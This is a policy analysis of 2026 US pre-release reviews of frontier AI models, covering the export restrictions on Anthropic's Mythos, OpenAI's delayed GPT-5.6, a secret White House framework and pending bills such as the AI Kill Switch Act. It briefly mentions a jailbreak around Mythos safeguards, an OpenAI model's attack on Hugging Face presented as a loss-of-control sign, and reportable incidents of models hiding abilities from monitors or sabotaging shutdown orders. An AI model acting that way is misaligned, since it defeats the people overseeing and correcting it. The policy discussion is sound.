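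No public order required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the restrictions placed on Anthropic. In the earlier invented example, a new model brings its developer $3 billion a year after running costs, or about $8.2 million a day. A 13-day delay would therefore cost about $107 million, ignoring any revenue from the preview. Suppose the only other risk is that the government shuts the model down if the developer doesn't wait. If the developer expects a shutdown to last 18 days, waiting makes financial sense only if the chance of a shutdown is above 72%. If it expects 90 days, the threshold falls to 14%. When OpenAI agreed to wait, nobody outside the government knew how long Anthropic's restrictions would last, which made the request much harder to refuse.

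Google also let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It was the third large developer to do this, and officials had not yet finished writing the rules for the practice.

### The framework nobody published

The order's deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. Two days later the White House called the framework complete but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through it privately with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. Some of those present still regarded it as a draft.

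Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Responsibility was also unclear. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary shared the lead. Because open-weight models were exempt, a developer could also avoid the review by publishing its model's weights.

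The framework was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question mattered in practice to Britain after the White House's September request about AISI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access is valuable and a company left out cannot find out why.

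The most recent government measures rely on the companies to check themselves. On 3 December the signatories of September's voluntary accord agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said each company would also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The published commitments do not require companies to get government permission before releasing a model.

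### Four marks of a licence

A licence usually involves a duty to ask for permission, a known standard, an official decision and a penalty for going ahead without approval. The table applies these four tests to the two June cases and to the framework that followed.

| Mark | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June | GPT-5.6, 26 June–9 July | Framework since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to ask | Yes, before giving foreigners access | None in law; officials made a request | None in law |
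| Known standard | None published | None published | Classified tests; officials briefed some companies on the framework |
| Official decision | Yes, on 26 and 30 June | Disputed | None published |
| Penalty for going ahead | Yes, under export law | None in law, but a risk of export controls | None in law, but the same risk |

Anthropic's case was almost literally licensing, because export law forbids exporting a controlled item without a licence. It differed from the 2023 proposals because the government acted after the release and formally restricted only foreigners. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not separate foreign customers from the others.

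The GPT-5.6 case meets fewer of the tests for licensing on paper, but OpenAI did not release the model widely until officials had reportedly agreed. "De facto licensing" is a fair name for that. Gao reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, called the wider arrangement a system of soft compliance. Ji thinks a developer cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

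An official who can block a product without stating the criteria has more power over the applicant than one who has to follow published rules, so the lack of a standard does not make the US reviews voluntary. Drug companies know broadly which trials they must run, whereas Anthropic had shown its model to the government in advance and still lost access to its market three days after release. Axios found that officials and companies had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify action. One source familiar with the dispute thought that such a measure might have prevented the export controls.

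The evidence on the framework itself is much weaker. It would help to know whether any developer has refused a review, released a covered model anyway and faced no consequences. But the threshold is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which models are covered.

American merger law is a closer comparison than the approval of medicines. Companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days. The deal does not need the government's approval, but the government can go to court to stop it. A review of frontier models could work the same way without becoming a full licensing system. But merger law has protections that the AI reviews lacked. Congress passed it, its thresholds are published, and the government must persuade a judge to stop a deal.

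### Approval, or a productive process?

Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. People with very different politics reached the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had really set up an involuntary system of prior approval.

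Conner's main fear is abuse, such as a president delaying one company's model while clearing a rival's, or giving one political party early access and denying it to the other. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's refusal to let the military use its models without restrictions. Conner also accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

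Axios reported that the White House replied that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6. That may be literally true, since officials could have asked for a delay and then dropped the request without signing anything. But waiting for the government to stop objecting delays a release just as waiting for approval does. The denial matters more for accountability, because if nobody made a decision, there is nothing to appeal and nobody to blame if the model turns out to be dangerous.

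After the wide release, Altman told CNBC that it had been "a very productive process" and that both sides would learn from their first attempt. This is some evidence that the review had some benefit for OpenAI, since working with government testers can reveal flaws and reassure customers. But it is weak evidence that the review was voluntary, because Altman had called the restriction bad news less than two weeks earlier and would need the same officials' goodwill for OpenAI's next model.

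### What Congress proposed instead

Several bills would give the government clearer powers over frontier models. None had become law by early December, and unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

| Proposal | How officials could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | By requiring government tests before release | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
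| Great American AI Act | By asking a court to block its deployment | Discussion draft of 4 June; led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | By suspending its development or deployment in an emergency | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | By ordering the company to shut it down in an emergency | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | By refusing approval before public release | Proposed in September |

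The AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, is closer to licensing than its title suggests. It would require the largest developers to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act two days after Trump signed his order. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft used the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Private auditors licensed by CAISI would have checked the companies' work.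 If an auditor found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the draft.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new dangers. Companies also complained, especially about the audits and the data they would have to share.

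Obernolte and Trahan then wrote a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including risk frameworks, audits and incident reports. The bill would license the auditors, but a developer could release a model without waiting for permission.

The commerce secretary could step in only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says the secretary would have to justify an emergency order, companies could challenge it in court, and fines could reach $10 million per violation per day. The summary also lists loss of control as an incident that companies must report, without mentioning any injury or death. That requirement might have covered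 OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which California officials decided their own law did not cover.

The attack led directly to the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu and other House members introduced two days after the attack became public. The bill would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to be able to cut off the model's users, stop it from running and shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report incidents such as a model hiding an ability from its monitors or sabotaging a lawful order to shut it down, according to Tom's Hardware. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Lieu's office cites the White House's actions against Anthropic and OpenAI among the reasons for the bill, and Lieu wants the government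 to have "clear authority and process" for such cases.

The proposed fines differ enough to change what a company would do. In the invented example, the model earns $8.2 million a day, so a developer could break the rules, pay the Great American AI Act's maximum fine of $1 million a day, and still make money. The FRONTIER Act's $10 million fine would take away that profit. Defying a shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act could cost up to $20 million a day.

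Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill and pressed for a committee to take it up in September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The data centre moratorium that leading House Democrats backed after the midterms would not set up a review of new models.

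### What a hacking model changed

Greg Allen predicted in 2024 that only an outside shock would push the US government beyond transparency rules. Anthropic's Mythos model came close to being such a shock, although it had caused no disaster. About two months after Anthropic announced the model, an administration that had promised to keep out of the industry's way ordered pre-release reviews. Ten days later, the administration forced a leading developer to withdraw its products. No new president or Congress had taken office in that time.

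The episode shows that a Western government can take a release decision away from a developer, at least for a few weeks. Export law already gave the president a usable power, though its legality was doubtful, so he needed no new statute. Officials could act on a specific ability and a reported way around the safeguards, without the complete safety test that senators lacked in 2023. Justifying action against one model on that basis was easier than writing a standard for all of them. The government was also directly exposed, since Mythos had reportedly found vulnerabilities in its own classified systems.

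The administration's quarrel with Anthropic may also have contributed. It could explain why officials gave Anthropic an order at 90 minutes' notice but made only a request of OpenAI. Concern about hacking, unlike the quarrel, explains why they held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and asked for early access to any company's most capable hacking models.

Hacking is also easier to demonstrate than most of the other dangers in the commissioned studies. Testers can safely let a model break into a computer they own, but not release a pathogen. The June order is therefore weak evidence of how the same government would respond to a suspected biological risk or to early signs that a developer was losing control of a model. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was such a sign. A bill followed within two days, but Congress had still not passed one more than four months later.
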